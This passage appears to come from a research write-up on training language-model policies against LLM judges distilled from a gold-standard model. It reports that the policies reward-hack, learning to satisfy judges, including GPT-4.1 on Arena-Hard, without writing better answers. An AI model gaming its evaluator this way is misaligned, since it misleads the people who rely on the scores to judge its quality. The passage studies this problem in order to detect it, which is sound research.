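Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not prevent it either. Judges' agreement with the gold standard on the test set barely predicted these results. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained with it earned far higher gold scores. The test set contains ordinary answers, whereas a policy in training moves towards whatever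 its judge scores highly.

In a smaller experiment, the judges compared two answers at a time, and the reward for a policy's answer was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The non-reasoning judge matched the gold standard's choice on 90.0 percent of test pairs, and the reasoning judge on 94.8 percent. The policies followed the same pattern as before. An error rate of 10 percent on ordinary pairs, measured against the model that supplied the labels, was enough for training to go wrong.

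After reading about 100 outputs, the researchers concluded that the policies with high gold scores had learned to satisfy judges rather than to answer better, so those scores don't show that the reasoning judges solved the problem. The effect also carried over to GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 compared answers on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, one of these 8-billion-parameter policies scored 89.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 percent.

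This makes other results on that benchmark harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reported that a policy trained with their reason-based judge scored 69 percent on the same creative-writing prompts, compared with 62 percent for one trained with the verdict-only judge. The policy may well write better, but we can't conclude that from an AI judge's score.

### What the gold standard can and can't show about human labels

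The design removes label noise by definition, because a label is correct if it matches the gold standard. The collapse under non-reasoning judges therefore came from the judges' remaining errors, which the policy trained long enough to exploit, and not from flipped labels. A developer who cleaned every label in a human dataset could still have this problem. The design also makes it affordable to score thousands of answers at every stage of training, which would be very expensive with human raters.

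The experiment can't show how a judge trained on human labels would behave. Its gold standard is one model applying one written standard, which a smaller model can learn to imitate closely. Human labels come from many people who make mistakes and have different tastes, so a judge trained on them would probably have more errors for a policy to exploit. The experiment doesn't measure how much sooner that judge's scores would diverge, but flipping a known share of the gold standard's labels before training the judges would test this directly.

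The reasoning judges were also trained to imitate the gold standard's full reasoning, nearly 1,000 tokens per answer. Without this imitation stage, the gold scores of the policies they trained fell. Human data rarely includes such detailed reasoning; HelpSteer3's raters, for example, wrote 10 to 50 words. The results of Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and of Hong and colleagues suggest that short reasons improve a judge, but neither study tested whether the judge stays reliable when a policy is trained against it for a long time.

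The gold standard can miss the same flaws as the judges trained on its labels, and then both scores rise while the answers get no better. In this experiment, people found the problem only by reading the answers. Having raters score a random sample of answers from each stage of training, without knowing which policy wrote each one, would show when the gold scores stopped tracking what people value.
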